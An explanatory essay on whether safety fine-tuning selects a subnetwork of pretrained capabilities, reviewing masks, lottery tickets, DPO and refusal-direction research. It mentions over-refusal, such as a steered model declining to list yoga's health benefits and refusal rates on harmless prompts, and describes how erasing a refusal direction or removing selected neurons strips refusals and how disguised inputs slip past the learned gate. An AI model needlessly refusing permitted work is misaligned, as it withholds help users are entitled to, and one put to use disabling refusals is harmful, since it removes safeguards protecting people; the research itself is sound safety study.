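# Is safety fine-tuning best understood as selecting a subnetwork of pretrained capabilities?

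## What it means to say that fine-tuning selects a subnetwork

Safety fine-tuning trains a large language model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules of conduct. It comes after pretraining, in which the model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting text, including harmful text. Developers can measure how safety fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, but it is harder to establish what changes inside the network, and researchers give competing accounts. On one account, fine-tuning adds little and mostly determines which existing parts of the network help produce an answer, as if some connections had been switched off and the rest left unchanged. The parts still switched on form a subnetwork, which fine-tuning is said to "select".

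### Networks and base models

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Each of its units, or neurons, takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a result. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before. The numbers that flow through the network are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

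Pretraining sets the network's weights. The network predicts how a document continues, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the true continuation more probable, over trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a "base model". It continues text and has no settled character of its own, though it can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if the text it is given looks like a conversation with one, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah explain in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026).

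Most of the effort in training a model goes into pretraining. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of an open family of models. Pretraining the base models used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion weights, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days, while all later training took about nine. Safety is only part of that later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, with 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies about 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs.

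### How safety fine-tuning works

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with the answers the developer wants, such as a refusal to help with a crime. The optimiser makes each of these answers more probable, token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs.

Preference data add a comparison. In the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), DPO for short, every request comes with a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻. Training minimises

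−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β·log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the model is kept close to the copy. The quantity falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the copy and the other answer loses it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, describes one source of such pairs. A model that has already had supervised safety training writes three answers to each harmful prompt, and where these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred one. The model could therefore already produce both behaviours before DPO began.

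In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for drifting far from the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result for this set-up. The best possible model gives each answer the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r is the reward and Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the copy refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and complies 90% of the time, a refusal earns a reward of 1 and compliance 0, and β is 0.25. The reward multiplies the weight of refusing by e⁴, about 55, and after rescaling the model refuses about 86% of the time. No new answer has entered the list; the odds among the old ones have changed. (A language model gives every string of text some tiny probability, so the restriction to old answers is weaker than it looks.)

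This can fairly be called selection, and Rafailov and colleagues write of "selecting" desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. But the selection is among answers. The weights do not appear in the formula, and many different settings of them could yield the same 86%. The training objective therefore does not determine whether training also selects among the parts of the network.

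Fine-tuning can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, to test a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model at successive stages of training. An automated judge found harmful help in 39.0% of the base model's answers and in 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose again after DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The other 61% of the base model's answers were not all refusals, because off-topic answers also counted as harmless.

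Refusal is the easiest safe behaviour to count, but developers train for other safe behaviours too. In its account of GPT-5, OpenAI described moving away from training models either to help fully or to refuse outright, because that approach can be brittle when a prompt's purpose is hidden. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to have a refusal boundary that can become more conservative for users flagged as high risk. Anthropic post-trains Claude Opus 5 towards the values in a written constitution, and also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards.

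### Masks and other changes to a network

Write W for the table of weights in one layer and W′ for the same table after fine-tuning. The update is the difference, W′ − W. A mask M is a table of the same shape that contains only zeros and ones, and applying it means multiplying entry by entry:

W′ = W ⊙ M

A one in M leaves the weight unchanged, and a zero removes the connection. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, adapt models of images and text with this formula and call the process "structural selection" over frozen weights. They also note that a mask can move a weight only towards zero, so it cannot enlarge a weight, turn a positive weight negative or revive a weight that is already zero. Ordinary fine-tuning can do all of these, so although applying a mask is one kind of weight update, very few updates can be expressed as masks.

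A sparse update changes a few weights and leaves the rest as they were. The changed weights may take any value, and the resulting network can still use all its connections. For instance, *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) trains only the weights attached to neurons that matter for a given language. The word "mask" can mislead here, because in *SliceFine* (2025) a mask picks out the weights to train, sometimes 1% of each table, and switches nothing off. Freezing weights also does not guarantee that the computation stays the same. As *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out, an unchanged neuron can receive different inputs once earlier parts of the network have changed.

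A low-rank update has the form W′ = W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and a B with eight columns, 65,536 numbers describe the entire update. That is 0.4% of the layer's 16.8 million weights, but BA can change every weight, so the update isn't confined to one part of the layer.

Researchers can also change a model's activations and leave its weights alone. A direction r is a list of numbers, one for each entry in a layer's activations h, and the intervention replaces h with h + αr, where α sets the strength. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a direction for sycophancy or sarcasm made an assistant show that trait. Latif and colleagues cite work that links refusal to a similar direction, which is strongly present in the activations when a model refuses and weak when it complies. A direction usually runs across many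 neurons, so finding one is not the same as finding a subnetwork.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Much of the talk about subnetworks goes back to *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), which proposed that a dense network with random initial weights contains a smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same initial weights, in at most as many steps. To find these "winning tickets", Frankle and Carbin trained small image classifiers, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again, usually over several rounds. Tickets with 10–20% of the weights, or fewer, matched the original network, but did far worse when they started from new random values. Later work narrowed the result. *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* (2021) describes experiments in which the effect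 nearly disappeared in deeper networks at large learning rates. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), such subnetworks are not known to exist in general at random initialisation, though they appear once the dense network has trained briefly.

A winning ticket still has to be trained, whereas the selection account of fine-tuning requires a subnetwork that works without further training. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) provides a closer precedent. It showed that masking a random network, without training any of its weights, could give 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives about 10%. The masks were derived from a trained copy of the network, however, so the result still depended on training. The selection account applies the same idea to pretrained weights instead of random ones.

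### Three claims in one

The statement that safety fine-tuning selects a subnetwork combines three claims. The capability claim is that the base model could already do whatever the fine-tuned model can do, given some prompt or small intervention. The selection claim is that fine-tuning works like a mask. The locality claim is that the part of the network that matters for safety is small and identifiable.

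The capability claim is part of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which formats to use. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the strongest version, that no amount of later training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) objects that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise meaning in this hypothesis. It proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program has access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt a model to strong performance.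 Base models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models needed far less.

Those tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the support for a claim about safety is indirect. The programs included small sets of training examples, adapters and prompts, none of which is a mask. A mask also may not be short, since an arbitrary mask over 7 billion weights takes up almost 900 megabytes at one bit per weight.

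Each claim can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a base model already writes refusals when a prompt asks for them, and fine-tuning shifts every weight slightly, some up and some down, until it refuses unprompted. Fine-tuning has added no new capability, but the change is not a mask and has no particular location. The random network of Zhou and colleagues is a case of selection alone. Masking was enough to make it read digits, but beforehand it had no digit-reading ability that a small intervention could have brought out, and the mask covered every layer. Training a few chosen neurons on a language absent from pretraining would be a case of locality alone. The change would be confined to a small, known place, but it would rewrite weights to add a new skill.

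### A worked example

Imagine a model whose decision to help depends on one score:

score = 2·request − 3·harm + 3·eagerness

Each of the three features is 1 when present in the input and 0 when absent, and the model complies when the score is positive. A harmful request, (1, 1, 1), scores 2, so the model complies. A harmless one, (1, 0, 1), scores 5. Three different repairs make the model safe:

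| Version | Harmful request | Harmless request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2, complies | 5, complies |
| Eagerness weight masked to 0 | −1, refuses | 2, complies |
| Harm weight changed from −3 to −6 | −1, refuses | 5, complies |
| New unit added that subtracts 3·harm | −1, refuses | 5, complies |

The three repairs are a selection, a modification and an addition. Within the usual range of inputs, they all produce the same decisions, including on requests without eagerness, so the decisions alone don't show which repair was made. The scores distinguish the masked model, which is less confident on the harmless request (2 against 5). An input outside the usual range also distinguishes it. With eagerness at 2, the masked model still refuses the harmful request while the other two comply. But the modified model and the one with the added unit compute the same score on every possible input,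 so telling them apart requires inspecting the weights.

The original model already refuses a harmful request when eagerness is absent (2 − 3 = −1), so the capability claim holds for all three repairs. The locality claim also holds for all three, because each repair changes a single weight or unit. The selection claim holds only for the mask, which works only because the original model's harm weight was already negative. If that weight had started at zero, no mask could have made the model distinguish the two requests, but setting the weight to −6 still would have.

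Selection has three main rivals as an account of what happens in real models. The gate view is that training adds a small mechanism that acts mainly on unsafe inputs and controls whether the model uses certain capabilities, while leaving the capabilities themselves unchanged. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) supports this view. A second view is that safe behaviour comes from many small changes across the whole network, which work together and whose combined effect no small subset can reproduce. The persona view of Marks and colleagues is that a base model can imitate many characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, a helpful Assistant whose traits determine what it will and will not do.

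## The case for selection: masks on frozen pretrained networks

The best evidence for the selection account comes from experiments in which researchers train a mask and leave the pretrained weights unchanged. If removing some of a frozen network's connections lets it perform a new task as well as a fine-tuned network does, then fine-tuning may not need to create new capabilities. Researchers ran such experiments on image classifiers in 2018 and on language models in 2020. Yu, Huang and colleagues did the same for refusal in *SafeEvo* (2026).

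### How training finds a mask

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, works by small adjustments, and there is no small adjustment between zero and one. Trying every mask is hopeless, since a layer with only 100 weights already has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, got round this by giving each weight w a second number, a score s, which can take any value. Training then repeats four steps:

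1. Compare each score with a threshold τ. The mask entry m is 1 if s ≥ τ and 0 otherwise.
2. Run the network on some training examples with the masked weights, so that a neuron's output is y = Σ w·m·x, summed over its inputs x.
3. Measure the error E and work out how it would respond to a change in each mask entry: ∂E/∂m = (∂E/∂y)·w·x.
4. Adjust the score by a small step against that gradient, s ← s − η·∂E/∂m, where η is the step size. The weight w stays as it was.

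The fourth step replaces the score's true gradient with an approximation. A score affects the error only by crossing the threshold, so a tiny change in the score almost always changes nothing, and its true gradient is zero. The procedure, called the straight-through estimator, ignores the threshold and applies the mask entry's gradient to the score as if the score and the mask entry were the same number. *Adding New Tasks to a Single Network with Weight Transformations* (Mancini, Ricci and colleagues, 2018) explains that this works because raising a score can never lower its mask entry, so the score always moves in the right direction, even though the size of the step is only a guess.

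Suppose a neuron has weights 0.8 and −0.6, with both inputs equal to 1, both scores at 0.01 and a threshold of 0.005. Both scores are above the threshold, so both weights are on and the output is 0.2. Suppose also that ∂E/∂y = −1, so raising the output would reduce the error. The gradients for the two mask entries are −0.8 and 0.6, and a step size of 0.01 changes the scores to 0.018 and 0.004. The second score is now below the threshold, so the negative weight is switched off and the output rises to 0.8. That weight can switch back on later, because the gradient in step 3 does not depend on whether the weight is on, so its score keeps changing.

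Mallya and colleagues used this same threshold and starting score, so training began from the intact pretrained network. After training, they discarded the scores and kept only the mask, which takes one bit per weight. A weight normally takes 32 bits, so each new task added about 3% to the storage. They wanted one network to serve many tasks with little extra storage, and were not trying to develop a theory of fine-tuning.

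### Results on images

The main test used VGG-16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. For each of five new tasks, Mallya and colleagues learned a separate mask and trained a new final layer in the ordinary way. The table gives the error rates.

| Task | New final layer only | Mask and new final layer | Separately fine-tuned network | Weights switched off |
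| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 36.49% | 20.99% | 21.30% | 14.09% |
| Car models | 54.66% | 11.87% | 12.49% | 17.03% |
| Flowers | 20.01% | 7.19% | 7.35% | 4.51% |
| Painters | 49.53% | 29.91% | 29.84% | 34.14% |
| Sketches | 58.53% | 22.70% | 23.54% | 27.23% |

The new final layer performs poorly by itself, so most of the adaptation must have come from the masks, which worked about as well as full fine-tuning. The tasks that were hardest for the final layer alone tended to need the most weights switched off. Flowers needed few, while paintings and sketches, which look least like photographs, needed many. The exact shares of switched-off weights also depend on the threshold and the starting scores, so they do not measure a fixed distance between tasks. Most of the switched-off weights were in the later layers.

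Mallya and colleagues also tried masks with a third value, −1, which reverses the sign of a weight, but the results were not significantly different. This supports the selection account because it suggests that switching connections off was enough, and that the option to reverse their signs added little.

Masks compared less well with fine-tuning on deeper networks. On ResNet-50 they made more errors than separate fine-tuning on all five tasks, by 0.9 to 4.3 points. The largest gap was on paintings (28.67% error against 24.40%). It shrank to 1.5 points when Mallya and colleagues also retrained the network's normalisation settings, which rescale the activations between layers. The best masking result on paintings therefore needed ordinary training of some parameters as well as a mask.

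Mancini and colleagues closed more of the gap by using the mask differently. They replaced each table of weights W with

k₀W + k₁ + k₂M + k₃(W ⊙ M)

where the four k's are ordinary trained numbers. Piggyback is the special case in which k₃ is 1 and the others are 0. But Mancini and colleagues found that they could drop the last term, the only one that switches anything off, and still reach state-of-the-art results on a standard set of ten image tasks. What remains adds one of two constants to every weight. That is a very compact update, but it isn't selection. Some of Piggyback's success may therefore come from having one trainable bit per weight, whatever the bit does.

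### Results on language

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three small language models that researchers mostly use to classify text and label words. Unlike Mallya and colleagues, they also masked the new final layer, which started with random weights, so they trained no weights. Each mask began with about 5% of its entries at zero. Starting with 95% at zero destroyed too much of what the model had learned, and starting with 1% also gave worse results.

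Across three models and the eleven tasks, which ranged from part-of-speech tagging to reading comprehension, masking and fine-tuning scored within one point of each other in 27 of 33 comparisons. The largest exception is RoBERTa on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the masked model scored 69.2% and the fine-tuned one 78.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small training set, about 2,500 examples, may have contributed. That can't fully explain the gap, because BERT and DistilBERT had the same examples and their masked versions scored about as well as their fine-tuned ones. RoBERTa scored nine points higher than BERT on this task after fine-tuning but had no lead after masking, so a mask trained this way failed to recover whatever made RoBERTa the better model here.

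A mask might score well only because of quirks in the training data, so Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on data from elsewhere. After training on one set of film reviews, masked BERT judged the sentiment of another set correctly 84.79% of the time, and fine-tuned BERT did so 85.25% of the time. On tweets, both versions did worse than always guessing the most common answer.

They then asked whether masking and fine-tuning reach related solutions. Let W₀ be the weights of the fine-tuned model and W₁ those of the masked one, and consider the blends

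W(γ) = W₀ + γ(W₁ − W₀), for γ between 0 and 1.

At γ = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its two values. On both tasks that Zhao and colleagues tried, detecting paraphrases and judging sentiment, accuracy stayed nearly constant along the whole line, even though averaging two trained networks can easily produce one that works worse than either. Accuracy was not similarly constant along the lines from the original pretrained BERT to the two trained versions, so the result does not simply mean that all nearby weights work equally well.

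This is the best reason to think that a mask does something similar to fine-tuning, rather than merely reaching the same score another way. It still leaves open whether the fine-tuning update resembles a mask, because a flat line between two networks doesn't show which weights fine-tuning moved or whether it moved them towards zero.

### Larger models

The evidence is thinner for models that write text. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested masks on two open models from Meta, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They gave every weight a score, as in Piggyback, but instead of using a threshold, they set the lowest-scoring 10% of weights within a chosen group of four layers to zero. The masks improved all 24 main results in mathematics, coding and instruction following, by 0.3 to 6.0 points. Random masks of the same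 size worsened every result, and further ordinary fine-tuning worsened most of them.

However, Zhang and colleagues applied these masks to models that had already been fully fine-tuned on the same data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score by 31.6 points, from 15.2% to 46.8%, and the mask added half a point. The largest gain from any mask was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 on instruction following, where fine-tuning had already added 42. The mask's share was greater where fine-tuning had achieved little. On HumanEval+, a programming test, fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score by 2.7 points and the mask added another 2.8. Fine-tuned networks evidently contain some weights that they would do better without, but these results don't show that a mask could have replaced the fine-tuning. All of the fine-tuning was also supervised. Zhang and colleagues left DPO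 and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to later work.

In the successor paper, *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues removed the first of these limitations. They put masks directly on a frozen pretrained language model and trained the masks until the model could answer questions about images, which it received through a separate vision network. The most striking result came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. On a test of questions about photographs, it scored 5.7% before any adaptation, 57.8% after full fine-tuning and 59.1% with a binary mask that switched off 0.05% of the weights. The mask did more than teach the model the answer format, since on yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, the score rose from 49.9%, about what guessing would give, to 86.6%.

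This is a much better result for the selection account, although it depended on how many weights were switched off. When Zhang and colleagues switched off 0.1% of the weights instead, the score on the photograph questions fell to 53.0%, and with 0.01% it was 56.1%. Their main experiments, which include models with up to 14 billion weights, use "soft" masks whose entries can take any value between zero and one. A soft mask can reduce a weight by a third, for example, so it has far more freedom than a mask that can only keep weights or switch them off. It is closer to ordinary fine-tuning in which no weight may grow in magnitude or change sign.

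*SliceFine* is sometimes grouped with this work because it also starts from the lottery ticket hypothesis. It hypothesises that pretrained networks have "winning slices". A slice is a block of neighbouring rows or columns in one table of weights, and any slice that is wide enough should be a winning one. Training that slice alone improves performance on a new task, and training a few slices across the layers can match full fine-tuning. A single row or column per table is often enough. The proposed explanation is that pretraining has already organised the activations around a few directions that matter for many tasks, and that a layer's slices are about equally able to act on those directions.

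But this is a sparse update, not a mask. It supports the capability claim, since the frozen remainder of the network evidently provides most of the capability. It fits the selection claim less well, because if a randomly chosen slice works as well as any other, fine-tuning does not need to find a particular subnetwork.

### From tasks to safety

None of the studies so far trained a model to be safe, so applying their results to safety is an argument by analogy. Masks can only remove connections, so if they match fine-tuning on tasks as different as naming birds and answering questions about pictures, the pretrained network probably already contained most of what those tasks required, though masks on random networks can also do much better than chance. Safety fine-tuning seems less demanding, because pretraining data contains a great many refusals and a base model already refuses some harmful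 requests. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that a base model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. So alignment training might work mostly by switching off whatever makes the model comply by default.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, come close to making this argument in general. They hold that human-like behaviours are "already embedded" in a model's weights rather than added by fine-tuning or prompting. They make their masks without gradient training. They run a model on examples of a persona, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, and score each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of the activation that feeds into it. The mask keeps the highest-scoring weights in each row. For opposite personas, a second version favours the weights whose inputs differ most between the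 two.

Safety training is meant to discourage some of the behaviours tested. On two-choice questions about seeking power, Llama 2 with 13 billion weights gave the power-seeking answer 41.0% of the time when a prompt described the persona, 56.5% with the best mask and 64.0% after supervised fine-tuning. For seeking wealth, the figures were 44.0%, 66.0% and 71.0%. Across the two models tested, the best masks beat prompting in every such comparison but trailed fine-tuning by 1.5 to 9 points. Nobody optimised these masks for the task, so trained ones might do better, but for now the gap is a reason to doubt that selection accounts for everything fine-tuning does.

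It is also unclear how much of each mask concerns the persona. Ye and colleagues report that masks for opposite traits, such as introversion and extraversion, differed in only about 1% of their entries, although a mask could switch off 60% of each layer. Most of what a mask removes therefore seems to have little to do with the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises the related worry that removing so many connections could damage fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks would miss. The damage was small on the benchmarks that Ye and colleagues ran. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 37.8% to 36.2% with the more damaging type of mask.

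### Masks trained for refusal

Yu and colleagues tested the argument on refusal. They froze the weights of base versions of three open models and learned masks using scores, a threshold and the straight-through estimator. Each mask entry controlled a whole neuron in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. The attention parts, which move information between tokens, stayed intact. Training rewarded masks whose selected neurons produced refusals when the other MLP neurons were off, and also required the network to comply without the selected neurons. A penalty kept the selected set small.

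They then measured refusals on a collection of harmful requests that had played no part in the training:

| Base model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, masked | Share of neurons kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.04% | 100% | 0.74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.15% | 100% | 0.80% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.63% | 100% | 0.75% |

No weights changed, and the models had received no safety fine-tuning, so a mask can bring out consistent refusal in a base model, as the selection account requires. Removing the selected neurons from the otherwise intact model cut refusals on a second benchmark to below 1% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 33–48% to about 90%. Removing the same number of neurons at random had a much smaller effect.

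A safe assistant has to answer harmless requests as well as refuse harmful ones, but the 100% figures don't measure whether the model still answers them, and the training objective doesn't reward it for doing so. A network that refused every request would perfectly satisfy the refusal part of the objective, and a test made up of harmful requests can't distinguish it from one that refuses selectively. The masked model could well be refusing indiscriminately, since more than 99% of its MLP neurons are switched off and a network may need very little machinery to produce a stock refusal. The experiment shows that the frozen weights contain the means of refusing, but not that a mask can make the model refuse at the right times, which is the harder part of what safety fine-tuning does.

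When Yu and colleagues wanted a usable model, they went back to training weights. Their alignment method keeps the mask M but uses it to decide where a low-rank update may act:

W′ = W + M·B·A

Here M selects the rows that belong to the chosen neurons, and all other weights keep their pretrained values. With supervised training on Llama-3-8B, harmful answers on the second benchmark fell from 50.3% to 5.7%, compared with 17.0% for a low-rank update without the restriction. The restricted model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while the unrestricted one refused 18.8%. Part of this difference came from general permissiveness, since the restricted model still gave harmful answers to 62.0% of the dangerous prompts in the same test, only slightly less than the base model's 64.5%. The method is also a sparse update, so its success supports the locality claim more than the selection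 claim.

No published study appears to train only a mask on a frozen base model with preference data. The closest is *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025), which freezes all the original layers and applies DPO to one added layer. This shows that preference training can leave the pretrained weights unchanged, but the method adds new weights rather than selecting from existing ones.

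The missing experiment could be run with DPO, because the gradient of its loss can update mask scores as easily as weights. Zhang and colleagues expect their mask fine-tuning to extend to DPO without difficulty. The experiment would need to compare a masked base model with an ordinarily trained one, using the same preference pairs, and count both harmful answers and wrongly refused harmless requests. If the masked model did as well on both measures, the selection claim would have the kind of support for safety that Zhao and colleagues gave it for text classification.

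## The case for a small gate added to unchanged capabilities

Training a mask can make a base model refuse, but a safe model must also refuse only when it should. On the gate view, fine-tuning adds a mechanism that controls when the model refuses and leaves its capabilities intact, including the harmful ones. Some of the evidence comes from very small models, whose capabilities researchers can specify exactly, and some from measurements on open chat models, which are base models after all their later training.

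### Wrappers around old capabilities

An early version of the idea comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They define a model as having a capability if a simple linear readout of its activations at some layer gives the right answer on the relevant inputs, even if the model doesn't output that answer. Fine-tuning could therefore delete an unwanted capability, amplify a competing one, or leave the capability in place and add a small transformation on top of it. In the last case, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old capability and g is the added transformation, which they call a "wrapper".

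In their main experiment, they pretrained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on strings from an artificial grammar. One of its tasks was to count the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, using strings in which b often or always occurred exactly once more than a. A model could get these right by counting a and adding one. When b had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings that allowed this shortcut.

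Judged by its outputs, such a model has stopped counting one letter and started counting another. But a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could still recover the number of a's. After gentle fine-tuning, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the old task and reduced it on the new one. Removing parts of the fine-tuned model thus brought back the base behaviour, as if fine-tuning had added something. The selection account describes the reverse, in which removing parts of the base model produces the fine-tuned behaviour.

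Jain and colleagues also tested models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. With one method of fine-tuning, 12% of stories still had a twist when retraining began, rising to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44% at the same points. The ability to write twists had evidently survived fine-tuning in some form.

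The counting task was unusually favorable to a wrapper, because the model only had to add one to the old count. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the higher of two rates, probes recovered the old count less well in models that relied on the shortcut. In networks whose original weights came from a hand-written program, the higher rate changed the computation itself when the shortcut was unavailable. Fine-tuning can therefore alter old capabilities, though learning a new task often doesn't require it.

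### Safety training in an artificial language

A year later, Jain and colleagues applied the same approach to safety in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* Their artificial language separates each task from its object. Designing a bomb is harmful, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is harmless, so whether a request is safe depends on both the task and the object.

The strings in this language are 15 to 25 symbols long and are generated by a grammar. Each task is a rule that replaces every symbol with another, and for each input the model must apply two tasks to one string. The grammar has two groups of branches. For strings from one group, eight of the ten tasks used in safety training are safe and two are unsafe; for strings from the other, two are safe and eight are unsafe. The model therefore has to consider the task and the string together. Safety fine-tuning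 taught it to carry out safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a null symbol, which represents a refusal.

Jain and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning on a network of about three million weights. Unlearning raised the probability of the desired output and directly lowered that of the undesired one. Every version scored at least 98.6% on safe inputs and at least 99.6% on unsafe ones.

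To see what had changed inside, they measured whether an input's activations a(x) lay closer to the average for safe inputs, μ_S, or to the average for unsafe inputs, μ_U:

τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

A positive τ means the input is closer to the safe average. Safety fine-tuning split the two groups into separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers, and DPO and unlearning moved them further apart than supervised fine-tuning did. The unsafe cluster also became long and thin, with a single direction accounting for nearly 62% of its variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

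The next step was to find what separated the clusters. Let W be the first weight matrix in an MLP before safety fine-tuning, and ΔW the change fine-tuning made to it. In the last two layers, ΔW had a substantial effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Its output also lay mostly in the left null space of W, the output directions that W itself did not use.

### Null spaces, and whether the update is an addition

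A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the idea. Let the inputs be "request" and "harm", each 0 or 1, and let

W = [1 0; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both outputs equal the request input, and harm has no effect. The null space of W consists of the inputs that W turns into zeros, so here it contains (0, 1), harm without a request. The left null space consists of the directions at right angles to every output that W can produce. Since the two outputs are always equal, it contains (1, −1), the direction in which they differ.

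Now add the update ΔW = [0 1; 0 −1], or instead mask the lower-left weight:

| Layer | Harmless request (1, 0) | Harmful request (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original W | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| W + ΔW | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| W with the lower-left weight masked | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The update leaves the harmless request alone and makes the outputs differ for the harmful one. Later layers can use that difference as a signal to refuse. The mask also moves the output into the unused direction, but it does so for both requests, so its signal says nothing about harm. (The example exaggerates in one respect. The original layer in Jain and colleagues' network need not have ignored harm, as W does here.)

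An update ΔW confined to the left null space of W cannot be a mask. For such an update, the products of matching entries in ΔW and W always sum to zero. A mask changes each removed weight w by −w, which contributes −w² to the sum, so the sum is negative whenever the mask removes a nonzero weight. By this test, the ideal version of the update is an addition, even if it only uses information the network already had.

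Real updates only approximate the ideal, and a mask that removes very few weights also gives a sum close to zero relative to the size of the tables. Another reason for caution is that the MLP table in this network takes in 192 numbers and puts out 768, so at least 576 output dimensions, three-quarters of the total, are unused before fine-tuning. Even a random update would on average put about three-quarters of its squared length there. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is more informative, because its updates wrote into the left null space much less than the safety updates did.

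Jain and colleagues also varied the strength of the update by using W + αΔW. As α increased, behaviour changed mainly on unsafe inputs. Raising α above 1 made the supervised model more robust without harming its performance on safe inputs. Disguised unsafe inputs that got past the training produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and ΔW hardly responded to them. A gate would fail in this way if it didn't detect the harm.

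Two of the findings also held in much larger models. Jain and colleagues compared Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion) with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions, and found the same clusters. The update's alignment with the left null space also appeared in Llama models. But the difference between a base model and its chat version includes all the later training, so these comparisons don't isolate safety fine-tuning as the experiments with the artificial language do.

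### The refusal direction

The stretched unsafe cluster has a possible counterpart in full-sized chat models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones to get a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, with little change to their other capabilities.

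The gate view predicts roughly this result. Refusal depends on a narrow signal, and the model's capabilities still work when that signal is interrupted. But many weights may help produce the direction, so the finding does not show that safety fine-tuning changed only a few of them. The finding also concerns chat models, so it does not settle whether base models already contain such directions.

Later work found more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on that controlled refusal, along with mixtures of the form

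λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero.

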